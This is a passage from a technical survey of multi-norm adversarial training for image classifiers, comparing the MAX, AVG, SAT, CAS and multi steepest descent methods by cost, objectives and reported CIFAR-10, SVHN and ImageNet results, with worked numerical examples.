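On image 2, one attack is clearly the strongest and still dominates, while the near-tie on image 3 gives nearly an average. This method still has to run every attack, but on MNIST, with L2 and L∞ attacks, it beat plain averaging by about one point of worst-case accuracy on one network and half a point on another.

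Another objection is that the perturbation with the highest loss need not cause an error, even when another perturbation does. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, shown here with ten classes. One perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each, so the prediction is still correct although the loss is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51, so the prediction is wrong although the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximizes the loss chooses the first perturbation and misses the error.

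With ten classes, a loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct prediction, because the correct class then has more than half of the probability. A loss above 2.30 guarantees an error, because the correct class has less than a tenth and some other class must have more. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong. Image 1 has a loss of 2.0 under the L∞ attack and 1.2 under the L2 attack, so MAX may train on the L∞ perturbation even though only the L2 perturbation fools the model.

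If training brings the highest of the three losses below 0.69, all three attacks fail on that image, whichever one MAX selected during training. This isn't guaranteed for images whose highest loss stays above that level. Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker maximize a margin instead of the loss. The margin is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so it is positive exactly when the wrong class scores higher than the correct one. Their full attack runs a separate search for every wrong class, which means nine searches per image on CIFAR-10. MAX could instead run the usual attacks and use the margin only to choose between the finished perturbations, which would add almost no computation. This would correct the final choice but not the search within each ball.

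The most serious practical problem for MAX is a weak attack, because the low loss it finds could equally come from good robustness in that norm. If the L1 attack on image 2 had found a loss of only 0.8 instead of 2.4, MAX would have trained on the L2 perturbation, and the objective on this batch would have dropped from 1.97 to 1.47. Training would have appeared to go better while the true worst-case loss stayed the same. The self-correction that protects MAX in the other cases fails here, because a growing weakness to L1 perturbations raises the measured loss only if the L1 attack can find them.

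The best reply is that this is a fault of the attack, and that better L1 attacks now exist than when Tramèr and Boneh proposed the method. But MAX still depends on well-tuned attacks. When Maini and colleagues searched over training settings on MNIST, only 10% of their MAX runs reached a worst-case accuracy above 40%, though AVG was even more sensitive to the settings. Counting how often each norm's attack is the strongest is an easy way to look for a poorly tuned attack, but the result is ambiguous because even a good L2 attack is almost never the strongest at the usual CIFAR-10 radii.

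MAX also tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Jiang and Singh attribute this to training on the worst perturbations, which move the images away from the distribution of clean ones. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the MAX network was about four percentage points less accurate on clean images than the AVG network. Whether this difference is acceptable depends on how likely an attack is, and the MAX objective has no term for that likelihood.

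### What it costs to run every attack

Most of the cost is forward passes, which compute the model's output, and backward passes, which compute gradients. An attack step needs one of each. Ordinary adversarial training with T attack steps therefore takes 2T passes for the attack and 2 for the weight update. MAX with K norms takes 2KT passes for the attacks, K forward passes to compare the finished perturbations, and 2 passes for the update:

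$$\frac{\text{cost of MAX}}{\text{cost of one norm}}\;\approx\;\frac{2KT+K+2}{2T+2}.$$

With three norms and ten steps, MAX takes 65 passes and training on a single attack takes 22, a factor of 2.95. More steps bring the factor closer to K. AVG skips the comparison but updates on all three perturbations, so it takes 66 passes.

Measured times are close to this count. Croce and Hein timed a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 on a single graphics card. An epoch took 151 seconds with L∞ attacks alone, 466 seconds with MAX and 479 seconds with AVG. At those rates, an 80-epoch training run takes 3.4 hours with L∞ attacks and 10.4 hours with MAX. The attacks don't depend on each other, so three graphics cards could run them in parallel, which would shorten the training time but not reduce the total computation.

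The factor of three assumes that every attack has the same number of steps. In general, the steps of all the attacks add up, and L1 attacks often need more. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh combined only two norms, but they used 10 L∞ steps and 20 L1 steps, three times as many as L∞ training alone. On ImageNet, Croce and Hein gave the L1 attack three times as many steps as the others, and an epoch took about 6 hours for L∞ or L2 and 20 hours for L1. MAX would need roughly 30 hours per epoch, or five times as long as L∞ training. Croce and Hein left it out of their ImageNet experiments because of the computation required.

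Dropping a norm reduces computation. Jiang and Singh's method includes a MAX-style loss over only the L1 and L∞ attacks, which they chose because those balls have the largest volumes. With ten steps per attack, two norms need 44 passes, twice as many as one. Leaving out L2 is reasonable when its radius is below √(ε₁ε∞).

Adding attacks increases the computation needed for training. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) considers 21 attack types, including simulated fog, snow and blur as well as the three norms. If every attack took the same amount of computation, running all of them at each step would take about 21 times as much as running one, so the paper's method selects a single attack for each step. Tramèr and Boneh had already identified this linear growth as an open problem. Avoiding it would require an efficient way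 to search the union of the attack sets all at once, which they suspected might be hard for sets that overlap as little as the L1 and L∞ balls.

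## Averaging over attacks (AVG) and drawing one attack at random (SAT)

MAX has to run every attack to find the worst one. An average can be estimated from one randomly chosen term, because the expected value of that term is the average. SAT therefore optimizes the same objective as AVG while running one attack per batch instead of three.

### The two procedures

AVG starts the same way as MAX. With L1, L2 and L∞ attacks and a batch of 128 images, one training step goes as follows.

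1. Hold the weights fixed and run a complete attack in each norm on every image.
2. Compute the mean loss over all 384 perturbed images.
3. Compute the gradient of this mean and update the weights once.

For n training images and K norms, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{p}\ \max_{\delta\in B_p(\varepsilon_p)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

Some papers, such as Croce and Hein's, write AVG as a sum over the norms, without dividing by K. The best weights are the same either way, but the sum's gradient is K times as large, which in plain gradient descent has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by K. AVG can also take too much memory. Tramèr and Boneh had to halve the batch size to train wide networks with it, and doubled the number of training steps to compensate. Processing one norm at a time and adding up the gradients before the update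 can avoid this problem.

SAT comes from Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*. Its training step is shorter.

1. Draw one norm at random, with probability 1/3 for each.
2. Run only that attack, on all 128 images.
3. Compute the gradient of the mean loss on the 128 perturbed images and update the weights once.

The next batch gets a new draw, so over an epoch each norm is used on about a third of the batches.

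### One objective, different cost and noise

Write g_p for the gradient of the batch loss under the attack in norm p, at the current weights. SAT uses g_p with probability 1/K, so its expected gradient is

$$\mathbb E[g_{\text{SAT}}]=\sum_p \frac1K\,g_p=\nabla_\theta\Big(\frac1K\sum_p L_p\Big)=g_{\text{AVG}},$$

where L_p is the batch loss in norm p. The equality holds for the same batch, weights and attacks. Most image networks also use batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network with statistics of the whole batch. The equality is then exact only if AVG passes the three sets of perturbed images through the network separately.

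After one update, AVG and SAT have different weights, so their later gradients differ too. However, wherever AVG's gradient over the whole training set is zero, SAT's expected gradient is also zero. SAT still moves around such a point because the gradients for the individual norms needn't be zero there. A falling learning rate makes these movements smaller.

AVG runs all K attacks and SAT runs one of them, so AVG needs K times as many forward and backward passes on average. This is true even if the L1 attack takes more steps than the others. Measured times come close to it:

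| Measurement | Attacks | SAT | AVG | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues, full CIFAR-10 training | 3 | 5.5 hours | 16.9 hours | 3.1 |
| Croce and Hein, one CIFAR-10 epoch | 3 | 161 s | 479 s | 3.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026, fine-tuning | 21 | 2,387 s | 47,241 s | 19.8 |

In exchange, SAT's updates are noisier. The table uses an invented model with two weights and learning rate η to show how, for small steps, an update on each norm changes all three losses.

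| Update | Gradient | L∞ loss | L2 loss | L1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT draws L∞ | (2, −1) | −5η | −0.5η | +4η |
| SAT draws L2 | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5η | −0.5η | −0.5η |
| SAT draws L1 | (−1, 2) | +4η | −0.5η | −5η |
| Sum of these three SAT updates | | −1.5η | −1.5η | −1.5η |
| Three AVG updates | (0.5, 0.5) each | −1.5η | −1.5η | −1.5η |

SAT reaches the same result as AVG, but its losses fluctuate more during training. An L∞ update reverses most of the progress from the preceding L1 update, and vice versa. If SAT draws L∞ twice in a row, the L1 loss rises by 8η before it can fall again.

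Such runs are common. With three norms, a CIFAR-10 epoch of 391 batches of 128 images should contain about three runs of five or more identical draws. Momentum reduces their effect by adding a fading sum of earlier gradients to each update. At the usual setting of 0.9, it averages over roughly the last ten batches, which will normally include all three norms. Another remedy would be to split each batch into thirds and attack each third in a different norm, so that every update reflects all three. This takes about as much computation as SAT.

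A comparison at equal computation also favours SAT more than the table suggests. With the computation AVG uses for one update on 128 images, SAT makes three updates on a total of 384 different images.

### What an average allows

AVG and SAT accept any exchange that lowers the mean loss, so a large gain in one norm can pay for a loss in another. Madaan and colleagues trained networks on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and the AVG network shows this clearly next to the MAX network:

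| Training | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 21.5 | 56.1 | 61.2 | 45.9 | 20.4 |
| MAX | 28.8 | 56.3 | 48.9 | 44.7 | 28.8 |

AVG is 12.3 points more accurate than MAX against L1 attacks and 7.3 points less accurate against L∞ attacks. Its average accuracy is higher, but its union accuracy is 8.4 points lower. The objective may not explain the whole difference, since Madaan and colleagues found MAX sensitive to the learning rate on SVHN and trained it with a much lower one.

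The average error bounds the union error too loosely to be of much use. The union error is at least the average error and at most K times as large. With three norms and an average error of 10%, the union error is between 10% and 30%. With an average error of 46%, which is typical of the CIFAR-10 networks discussed here, it is between 46% and 100%.

The mean loss gives an even weaker bound on the union error. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69, so the union error can't exceed three times the mean loss divided by 0.69. This limit is above 100%, and so rules nothing out, once the mean loss is above 0.23. A network with an average error of 46% is already past that point, because its mean loss is at least 0.32.

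Published models show a large gap between average and worst-case accuracy. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for automated robustness testing, covers ten models from RobustBench. Their accuracy averaged over several norms was 12.3 percentage points below their L∞ accuracy, and their worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points below it. The average was therefore 11.2 points higher than the worst case.

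A result's label does not always show correctly whether it is an average or a union accuracy. *Generalist++* (2025), which includes AVG among its baselines, reports a figure called "Union" but defines it as the average of the L∞ and L2 accuracies. A model with accuracies of 50% and 70% in those norms would score 60% by this definition, but its true union accuracy could be at most 50%.

### The case for using every attack

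The average error makes it easy to see the trade-off between robustness in one norm and robustness in another. Tramèr and Boneh use it in their proof that robustness to L1 and L∞ perturbations can be mutually exclusive.

Their artificial task has two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with it. A small L∞ perturbation can make all the weak features look like those of the other class, and an L1 perturbation of size 2 can flip the strong feature. An input of class +1 after the L∞ attack and an input of class −1 after the L1 attack then both have a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1, so no classifier can tell them apart.

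A classifier's accuracies against these two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100%, so any gain against one is an equal loss against the other. Its average accuracy against the full L1 and L∞ threat models cannot exceed 50%, which a classifier that always answers +1 also achieves. Union accuracy has the same limit, because the union error is never below the average error.

AVG also trains on every finished perturbation. Because it averages the losses instead of selecting the largest, a tiny change in nearly equal losses can't switch its update from one norm to another.

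However, AVG did not always give the highest average robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with L1 and L∞ attacks, Tramèr and Boneh's AVG network averaged 62.5%, compared with 64.1% for their MAX network. The AVG network, too, classified every training image correctly under attack. When a network fits its training data that well, nearly all the losses are low and the two objectives differ little, which may be why the results were so close.

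Another of their experiments suggests that AVG can miss good solutions. They used AVG to train a network on L∞ attacks together with small rotations and shifts, and its average accuracy was 73.0%. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at the edges, so a model could check for those pixels and pass the image to one of two specialized networks. Judging from the accuracies of their single-attack networks, this would give an average of about 77%, but the network trained with AVG did not learn this rule.

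### The case for one random attack, and what SAT achieved alone

Madaan and colleagues conjecture that training must cover the whole threat model, but not all at once. SAT draws one attack at random for each batch, so the computation per batch doesn't grow with the number of attacks in the set. They also argue that the randomness helps the model generalize, because it prevents overfitting to a single type of perturbation.

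The argument about compute is sound. The argument about overfitting is convincing when SAT is compared with single-norm training, but AVG also trains on every norm, so any advantage over AVG would have to come from the noise itself. Croce and Hein provide a little evidence for such an advantage. They tested wide networks against eight kinds of attack absent from training, including stick-on patches, fog and snow. The SAT network withstood all eight on 13.8% of images and the AVG network on 10.9%. Much of the difference could come from the snow attack, where SAT led by about eight points.

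SAT is only one part of the method that Madaan and colleagues propose, which they call MNG-AC, and the results of the full method should not be credited to SAT. MNG-AC adds a consistency loss, which penalizes the classifier for giving different predictions on three versions of an image: the original, the attacked one and one with added noise. If these predictions are the probability distributions p₁, p₂ and p₃, and M is their mean, the penalty is

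$$\mathcal L_{\text{ac}}=\tfrac13\sum_{k=1}^{3} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_k\,\|\,M),$$

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The penalty is zero when all three predictions agree. In the reported experiments it has a weight of 12 relative to the ordinary loss.

A second, small network, the generator, produces the noise. At each step, the method temporarily updates the classifier on the noisy images and measures the updated classifier's loss on the attack drawn for that batch. It adjusts the generator to lower this loss, so that training on the noise improves robustness to attacks. It then updates the real classifier on the attack loss and the consistency loss.

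Madaan and colleagues also trained versions without some of these parts. The CIFAR-10 figures below are for a wide ResNet and are averaged over three runs. The attack radii are 8/255 for L∞, about 0.5 for L2 and about 7.8 for L1.

| Training | No attack | Average of three norms | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 86.0 | 53.7 | 34.1 | 16.9 |
| SAT alone | 86.6 | 54.6 | 35.0 | 5.5 |
| SAT, consistency loss, random noise | 80.3 | 55.4 | 40.6 | 6.8 |
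| SAT, consistency loss, learned noise (MNG-AC) | 81.7 | 57.2 | 41.4 | 8.4 |

SAT alone did slightly better than AVG and took a third of the time. Its lead was larger on SVHN, where its union accuracy was 26.2% against AVG's 20.4%. On CIFAR-10, the full method's union accuracy was 6.4 points higher than SAT's, and the consistency loss with plain random noise accounted for 5.6 of those points. That gain came with a drop of about six points in accuracy on unaltered images. Madaan and colleagues conclude that SAT saves time but does not improve robustness.

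Their L1 results call for some caution. Their network trained only on L1 attacks kept 80.7% accuracy against L1 attacks but 0.0% against L2 attacks, whereas Croce and Hein's L1-trained network kept 64.9% against L2 attacks. This suggests that the older L1 attacks were too weak in training, and perhaps in testing.

Croce and Hein repeated the comparison between SAT and AVG with stronger test attacks and a larger L1 radius of 12. After full training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, union accuracy was 40.4% for SAT and 40.1% for AVG. After three epochs of fine-tuning an L∞-trained network, it was 41.0% for SAT and 40.6% for AVG, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 over five runs. SAT used a better L1 attack in training, so its small lead is weak evidence that it is the better method. Similar results are expected because the two methods have the same expected gradient.

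### When repeated draws push the weights too far

In 2026, Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one that proposed weighted attacks in 2019) argued that the noise in SAT can do lasting damage. If training draws the same attack several times in a row, the weights may leave the region where the model resists the other attacks. They call this movement parameter drift.

They began with an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network and fine-tuned it for three epochs on one attack after another, measuring robustness to all the attacks before and after each round. Overall, the losses in robustness outweighed the gains. Training on L∞ attacks made the network more robust to L2 attacks, but training on L2 attacks made it less robust to L∞ attacks.

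To explain this, Wang and colleagues derive a limit on how far the weights can safely move. Suppose that a network has been trained on attack p and has reached the weights θ₁. Training on attack q then moves the weights by Δθ. Let R be the average of the expected losses under the two attacks, ψ the angle between the gradient of R and the gradient of the loss under q, and λ the largest curvature of R at θ₁. To second order, the change in R satisfies

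$$\Delta R\ \lesssim\ -\lVert\nabla R\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\cos\psi+\tfrac12\lambda\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the benefit of moving partly in the right direction, and it grows in proportion to the distance. The second is the possible harm from curvature, which grows with the square of the distance and eventually wins. The average loss is sure to fall as long as

$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert<\frac{2\lVert\nabla R\rVert\cos\psi}{\lambda},\qquad \psi<90^\circ .$$

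The same reasoning works for three norms. In the two-weight model above, the average gradient has length 0.71 and is at an angle of about 72° to the L∞ gradient. If λ is 10, the safe distance in the L∞ direction is 0.045. With a learning rate of 0.01, each L∞ update moves the weights by 0.022, so two L∞ draws in a row use up the safe distance and a third may raise the average loss. This calculation treats the gradient as constant over the run. An AVG update follows the average gradient, so cos ψ = 1 and the safe distance is 0.141, enough for about twenty updates.

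The derivation assumes that every image has a single worst perturbation, with no ties, and that this perturbation changes smoothly with the weights. It also assumes that the average loss has a well-defined curvature, positive in at least one direction, and that the whole movement of the weights is small and runs against the gradient for attack q. The limit is cautious because it assumes the largest curvature in whatever direction the weights move, so exceeding it need not do harm. Wang and colleagues recommend using practical estimates of these quantities only as guidance. The result concerns the average loss, so even a safe step can lower union accuracy.

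### Choosing the attack with a bandit rule

Wang and colleagues propose Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS) as a remedy. CAS still runs one attack per batch, but it changes the probability of choosing each attack during training. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts must divide coins between trying new machines and playing the best one so far. Each attack is a machine, and the payout is the improvement in robustness from training on it.

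The reward R_v for attack v has two parts. The first measures how fast the logarithm of the loss under attack v fell over its most recent uses. The second estimates how training on v affects robustness against other attacks. For every other attack k, CAS divides the change in log loss between the last two times it used k among the attacks it used in between, according to how often it used each.

Suppose the L∞ loss was 2.0 at one draw and 1.8 at the next, and the five batches in between used L1 attacks three times and L2 attacks twice. The logarithm of the loss fell by 0.105. With equal attack weights, L1 gets three fifths of the credit, 0.063, and L2 gets 0.042. This estimate is crude because the two losses come from different images, and because both attacks would receive credit even if the L2 batches lowered the L∞ loss while the L1 batches raised it.

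CAS turns the rewards into probabilities in two steps:

$$s_v=\exp(\alpha R_v)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log\sum_j N_j}{N_v}},\qquad \pi_v=\frac{w_v\,s_v}{\sum_j w_j\,s_j}.$$

N_v is how many times training has used attack v, and w_v is a weight that the user chooses. The square root shrinks as N_v grows, which favours attacks that CAS has rarely tried. The constant α, set to 10, controls how strongly the rewards affect the choice. In the example, the L1 credit alone would give exp(0.63), or 1.9, and the L2 credit alone would give 1.5. The counts need to start at 1, as the paper's text specifies, because the zeros in its pseudocode would cause a division by zero. After the attack, CAS trains the classifier on a loss that puts 8/9 of the weight on the attacked images and 1/9 on the unaltered ones.

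Because the probabilities are no longer equal, CAS's expected gradient differs from AVG's. Wang and colleagues prove that if the probabilities settle down on average, training converges to the network weights that minimize a weighted average of the losses. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the network weights, which is untrue of neural networks, and that the learning rate falls over time, while the experiments use a fixed one. Even where the proof applies, training still minimizes an average, so as with AVG, it can trade robustness to attacks in one norm for robustness to attacks in another.

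### The test on 21 attacks

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 for ten epochs on their 21 attacks, with the usual radii for L1, L2 and L∞. On CIFAR-10 the L1, L2 and L∞ attacks each had a weight of 6 and the other 18 attacks each had a weight of 1, so the two groups counted equally in the weighted average. The table gives means over five runs on CIFAR-10, except for the times, which are averaged over three datasets.

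| Method | No attack | L1, L2 and L∞ average | Average of 18 others | Weighted average | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.9 | 31.1 | 35.9 | 33.5 | – |
| SAT | 84.6 | 53.8 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 2,387 |
| Fixed order of attacks | 82.9 | 54.0 | 48.5 | 51.2 | 2,375 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 53.5 | 49.5 | 51.5 | 47,241 |
| PCGrad | 84.4 | 53.8 | 50.4 | 52.1 | 47,824 |
| CAS | 85.3 | 52.9 | 50.7 | 51.8 | 2,408 |

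Like AVG, PCGrad computes the gradients for all the attacks, but when two gradients conflict, it removes the conflicting part before combining them. It had the highest weighted average on CIFAR-10 but took about twenty times as long to run as CAS.

SAT and AVG perform almost equally here, which is evidence against the idea that drift seriously harms SAT. AVG uses all 21 attacks in every update, so it can't have an unlucky run of draws, yet its weighted average is only 0.05 points higher than SAT's on CIFAR-10. It is 0.1 points lower on CIFAR-100, the version with 100 classes, and 0.4 points higher on SVHN. Going through the attacks in a fixed order also removes the randomness, and it did no better than SAT on any of the three datasets. The randomness does make results vary more between runs. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the weighted average was 0.40 for SAT, 0.23 for AVG and 0.15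 for the fixed order.

CAS beat SAT by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, about one standard deviation. Its lead on SVHN was more convincing, at 57.8% against 55.9%, but its weights there favoured snow, blur and fog. Crediting each attack for its effects on other attacks seems to matter most. Without that credit, CAS's average on CIFAR-10 fell to 51.4%, the same as SAT's.

The CIFAR-10 results give no reason to prefer CAS if only L1, L2 and L∞ attacks matter. CAS averaged 52.9% over the three norms, compared with 53.8% for plain SAT. Doubling the weight on the norms raised CAS's average to 53.2%, and raising α to 50 lowered it to 50.6%. On CIFAR-100, CAS was ahead of SAT by half a point. These figures are all averages, and Wang and colleagues do not report union accuracy, so their experiments do not show whether CAS improves a model's resistance to an attacker who picks the best norm for each image.

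### Drawing one norm per batch in current work

Sampling is most attractive when running every attack would be too slow, as on ImageNet. There, Croce and Hein found that a single epoch of SAT raised union accuracy from 0.0% to 19.4% for an L∞-trained ResNet-50 and from 13.5% to 21.1% for an L2-trained one. Their method, E-AT, also draws one attack per batch, but bases the probabilities on the model's current robust errors.

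In 2026, Yan and colleagues trained on attacks drawn at random from only two norms, L1 and L∞, so their objective averages over those two, and L2 attacks appear only in testing. Training a large wide ResNet for 100 epochs with ordinary stochastic gradient descent took 51 hours and 59 minutes with both norms, compared with 51 hours and 47 minutes for L∞ alone and 52 hours and 18 minutes for L1 alone. With the same optimizer, a ResNet-18 trained on both norms reached a union accuracy of 40.4%, compared with 8.1% when trained on L∞ alone, 17.1% on L1 alone and 20.5% on L2 alone.

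## Picking the best norm at every inner step (multi steepest descent)

SAT saves computation by running one attack per batch, but it trains on an average. Multi steepest descent (MSD) also runs only one attack, but it uses every norm within that attack to search for the highest loss in the union of the balls, which is the same target as MAX. Maini and colleagues published MSD in 2020 as an attempt to search the union efficiently, which Tramèr and Boneh had left as an open problem.

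### The algorithm step by step

MAX and AVG keep a separate perturbation for each norm. MSD keeps a single perturbation δ for each image and changes it as follows.

1. Start from δ = 0. (In their slides, Maini and colleagues also allow a random start.)
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Use this one gradient to work out the steepest-descent step in each norm, each with its own step size. Add each step to δ separately and project each result onto the ball of the same norm. This gives three candidates.
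4. Compute the loss for each candidate. The candidate with the highest loss becomes the new δ, and the other two are dropped.
5. Go back to step 2, and after T iterations return the last δ.

Write v_p for the step in norm p, P_p for the projection onto its ball and t for the iteration. Steps 3 and 4 are then

$$\delta_p^{(t+1)}=P_p\big(\delta^{(t)}+v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big)\ \text{ for each } p,\qquad \delta^{(t+1)}=\underset{\delta_p^{(t+1)}}{\arg\max}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_p^{(t+1)}),y\big).$$

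The weight update is the same as in ordinary adversarial training.

MSD is ordinary PGD when there is one norm. With three norms and a single iteration, it gives the same perturbation as MAX with one-step attacks from the same starting point. The methods differ from the second iteration onward because MAX continues from all three perturbations, while MSD continues from one.

As with MAX, the code must compare the losses image by image. Algorithm 1 in the paper projects onto the balls but not onto the pixel range, so the code should also clip each candidate to that range before comparing losses. Otherwise it can pick a candidate because of a change that clipping later removes.

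The algorithm returns the last perturbation even if an earlier one had a higher loss. This can happen because step 4 compares the candidates only with each other, not with the current δ. Storing the best perturbation for each image would add almost no computation, since the trial passes already compute all of these losses.

### The argument against separate attacks

Maini and colleagues call separate attacks myopic because each is restricted to a single ball. MSD is meant to remove that restriction. Its perturbation can start with L1 steps, move outside the L∞ ball, and return to it later if an L∞ candidate has the highest loss. Maini and colleagues describe the combined attack as "potentially stronger than the combination of independent adversaries".

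Picking the norm at every step doesn't enlarge the set of possible perturbations, because MSD projects every candidate onto one of the balls that the separate attacks also search. MSD therefore can't improve on MAX with exact attacks. It can only help the search, by reaching a high local maximum of the loss that a single-norm attack would miss from its usual starting point.

The potential gain depends on the norm. Mądry and colleagues restarted L∞ attacks many times and found local maxima with nearly equal loss, which suggests that a different search path would add little for L∞. L1 attacks have more room for improvement because older ones often found perturbations much weaker than the worst one.

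The projections also make it hard to move between balls. On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues used an L1 step of size 1.0 spread over 5 to 20 colour values, so each value changes by 0.05 to 0.2. If MSD takes one L1 step, the projection for the next L∞ candidate cuts each of those changes to the L∞ radius of 0.03, which removes between 40% and 85% of the change.

Switching from L∞ to L1 is no easier. An L∞ step of 0.003 changes all 3,072 values, so two steps in the same direction have an L1 size of 18.4. The L1 candidate must then be cut by more than a third to fit within the L1 radius of 12. The L2 ball leaves a little more room, because three such L∞ steps have an L2 size of 0.499, just under the radius of 0.5. With these settings, the attack can switch norms without losing much of its accumulated change only in the first few of the 50 iterations, and the early choices can decide where it ends.

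### Step sizes decide which norm wins

The dual-norm formula for attack strength also predicts which candidate MSD will keep. When the loss is close to linear, the candidate with the highest loss before projection comes from the norm with the largest product of step size and dual norm of the gradient. The radii do not appear in this product.

Take an image with four colour values and the gradient (4, 1, −1, 0.5):

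| Step | Step size | Dual norm of the gradient | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.1 | 6.5 (sum of absolute entries) | 0.65 |
| L2 | 0.2 | 4.27 (length) | 0.85 |
| L1 | 0.3 | 4 (largest absolute entry) | 1.20 |

MSD keeps the L1 candidate. If we halve the L1 step to 0.15, the L1 candidate's gain falls to 0.6 and MSD keeps the L2 candidate instead, even though the image, the network and the three balls are unchanged.

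The step sizes can exclude a norm. By the same reasoning as for the radii, the L2 step can give the largest gain on a linear loss only if its size is greater than √(α₁α∞), where α₁ and α∞ are the L1 and L∞ step sizes. The CIFAR-10 steps in the 2020 paper were 0.003 for L∞, 0.02 for L2 and 1.0 for L1, so the threshold is about 0.055. The L2 step is well below that, so it can never give the largest gain before projection. Spreading the L1 step over as many as 20 values weakens it, but not enough to change this result. The L2 candidate can still be chosen if projection or the pixel range reduces the other two steps.

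On MNIST the step sizes were 0.01 for L∞, 0.1 for L2 and 0.8 for L1. The L2 step size is above the threshold of 0.089, so the L2 step can be the best of the three, but only in a narrow range. If the gradient has k equal nonzero entries and zeros elsewhere, the L1 step is best for k below 64, the L2 step for k between 64 and 100, and the L∞ step for k above 100.

The step sizes can therefore be used to steer the training. Maini and colleagues found that changing them relative to each other could counteract an unwanted bias towards one norm in MSD, but not in MAX or AVG. In MSD, the step sizes affect every comparison between norms. In MAX, a step size affects only how an attack moves within its own ball, and once the attack has enough steps to get near its maximum, a different step size barely changes the loss that MAX compares.

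Maini and colleagues' evidence comes from the first layer of their MNIST networks. In L∞-trained networks, many first-layer filters have only one weight that isn't close to zero, and networks with such filters are often vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients. Changing the L∞ step size from 0.01 to 0.03 visibly changed the filters of the MSD networks, while those of the MAX networks stayed nearly identical. They caution that the number of such filters doesn't reliably predict how robust a network is, so the comparison shows that the step sizes have an effect but not which sizes are best.

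Training with MSD can therefore favour different perturbations in different papers. In the comparison by Croce and Hein, the L∞ step was a quarter of its radius (0.0078) and the L2 step was a third of its radius (0.167). For a gradient with k equal entries, the L2 step beats the L∞ step up to k = 451 with these step sizes, but only up to k = 44 with those in the 2020 paper. A report of MSD results needs to include the step sizes as well as the radii.

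### Does MSD find the worst point of the union?

Neither the algorithm nor the shape of the union guarantees that MSD finds the maximum of the inner problem. Maini and colleagues nonetheless present MSD as a way to "directly solve" that problem, and Xiao and colleagues class it with MAX as a second algorithm for the worst-case objective. A small example shows how MSD can miss the maximum.

This example uses the same gradient, (4, 1, −1, 0.5), and the original steps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The loss is exactly linear, there is no pixel-range constraint, and the radii are 0.3 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 0.52 for L1. The table gives the rise in the loss for each candidate after projection.

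| Iteration | L∞ candidate | L2 candidate | L1 candidate | New perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.20 | (0.3, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 1.45 | 2.05 | 2.08 | (0.52, 0, 0, 0) |
| 3 | 1.45 | 2.06 | 2.08 | (0.52, 0, 0, 0) |

From the third iteration on, MSD stays at a point on the edge of the L1 ball that raises the loss by 2.08. The best L2 perturbation, about (0.47, 0.12, −0.12, 0.06), raises it by 2.14. An ordinary L2 attack with the same step size reaches that perturbation in three steps, so MAX would have found the worst point.

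MSD is not restricted to one ball, but it compares the norms only by their loss after a single step, and the best choice after one step is not always the best at the end. Here the L1 step raises the loss most at first, but it reaches the boundary of its ball sooner. To get from (0.52, 0, 0, 0) to the better L2 perturbation, MSD would first have to accept the L2 candidate, which has a loss of 2.06. It never does, because the L1 candidate's loss stays at 2.08.

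The step sizes cause the problem in this example. On a linear loss, the worst norm is the one with the largest product of radius and dual norm. Xiao and colleagues derive that the worst-case loss in linear regression similarly depends, for each norm, on the radius times the dual norm of the model's weights. MSD's first choice uses the step size in place of the radius. Here the L1 step is 58% of its radius, the L2 step 40% and the L∞ step 33%, so MSD favors L1 more than the radii justify.

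If every step is the same fraction of its radius, the two rankings agree. On a linear loss, starting from zero and with no ties, MSD then picks the worst norm first and keeps picking it, because the gradient stays the same and projecting the other candidates can only lower their loss. It ends at the worst point of the union. With steps of 40% of the radii above, the first gains are 0.78 for L∞, 0.85 for L2 and 0.83 for L1, and MSD reaches 2.14 in three iterations. Halving only the L1 step also gets MSD to the worst point here.

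The published step sizes are a different fraction of the radius for each norm. On CIFAR-10 they are 10% for L∞, 4% for L2 and 8% for L1, and on MNIST they are 3%, 5% and 8%. Using the same fraction for every norm would be a sensible starting point, but it comes with no guarantee on a real network.

More iterations alone do not fix the problem. With ten times as many steps, each a tenth as large, MSD still ends at 2.08 in the example because the order of the gains is the same.

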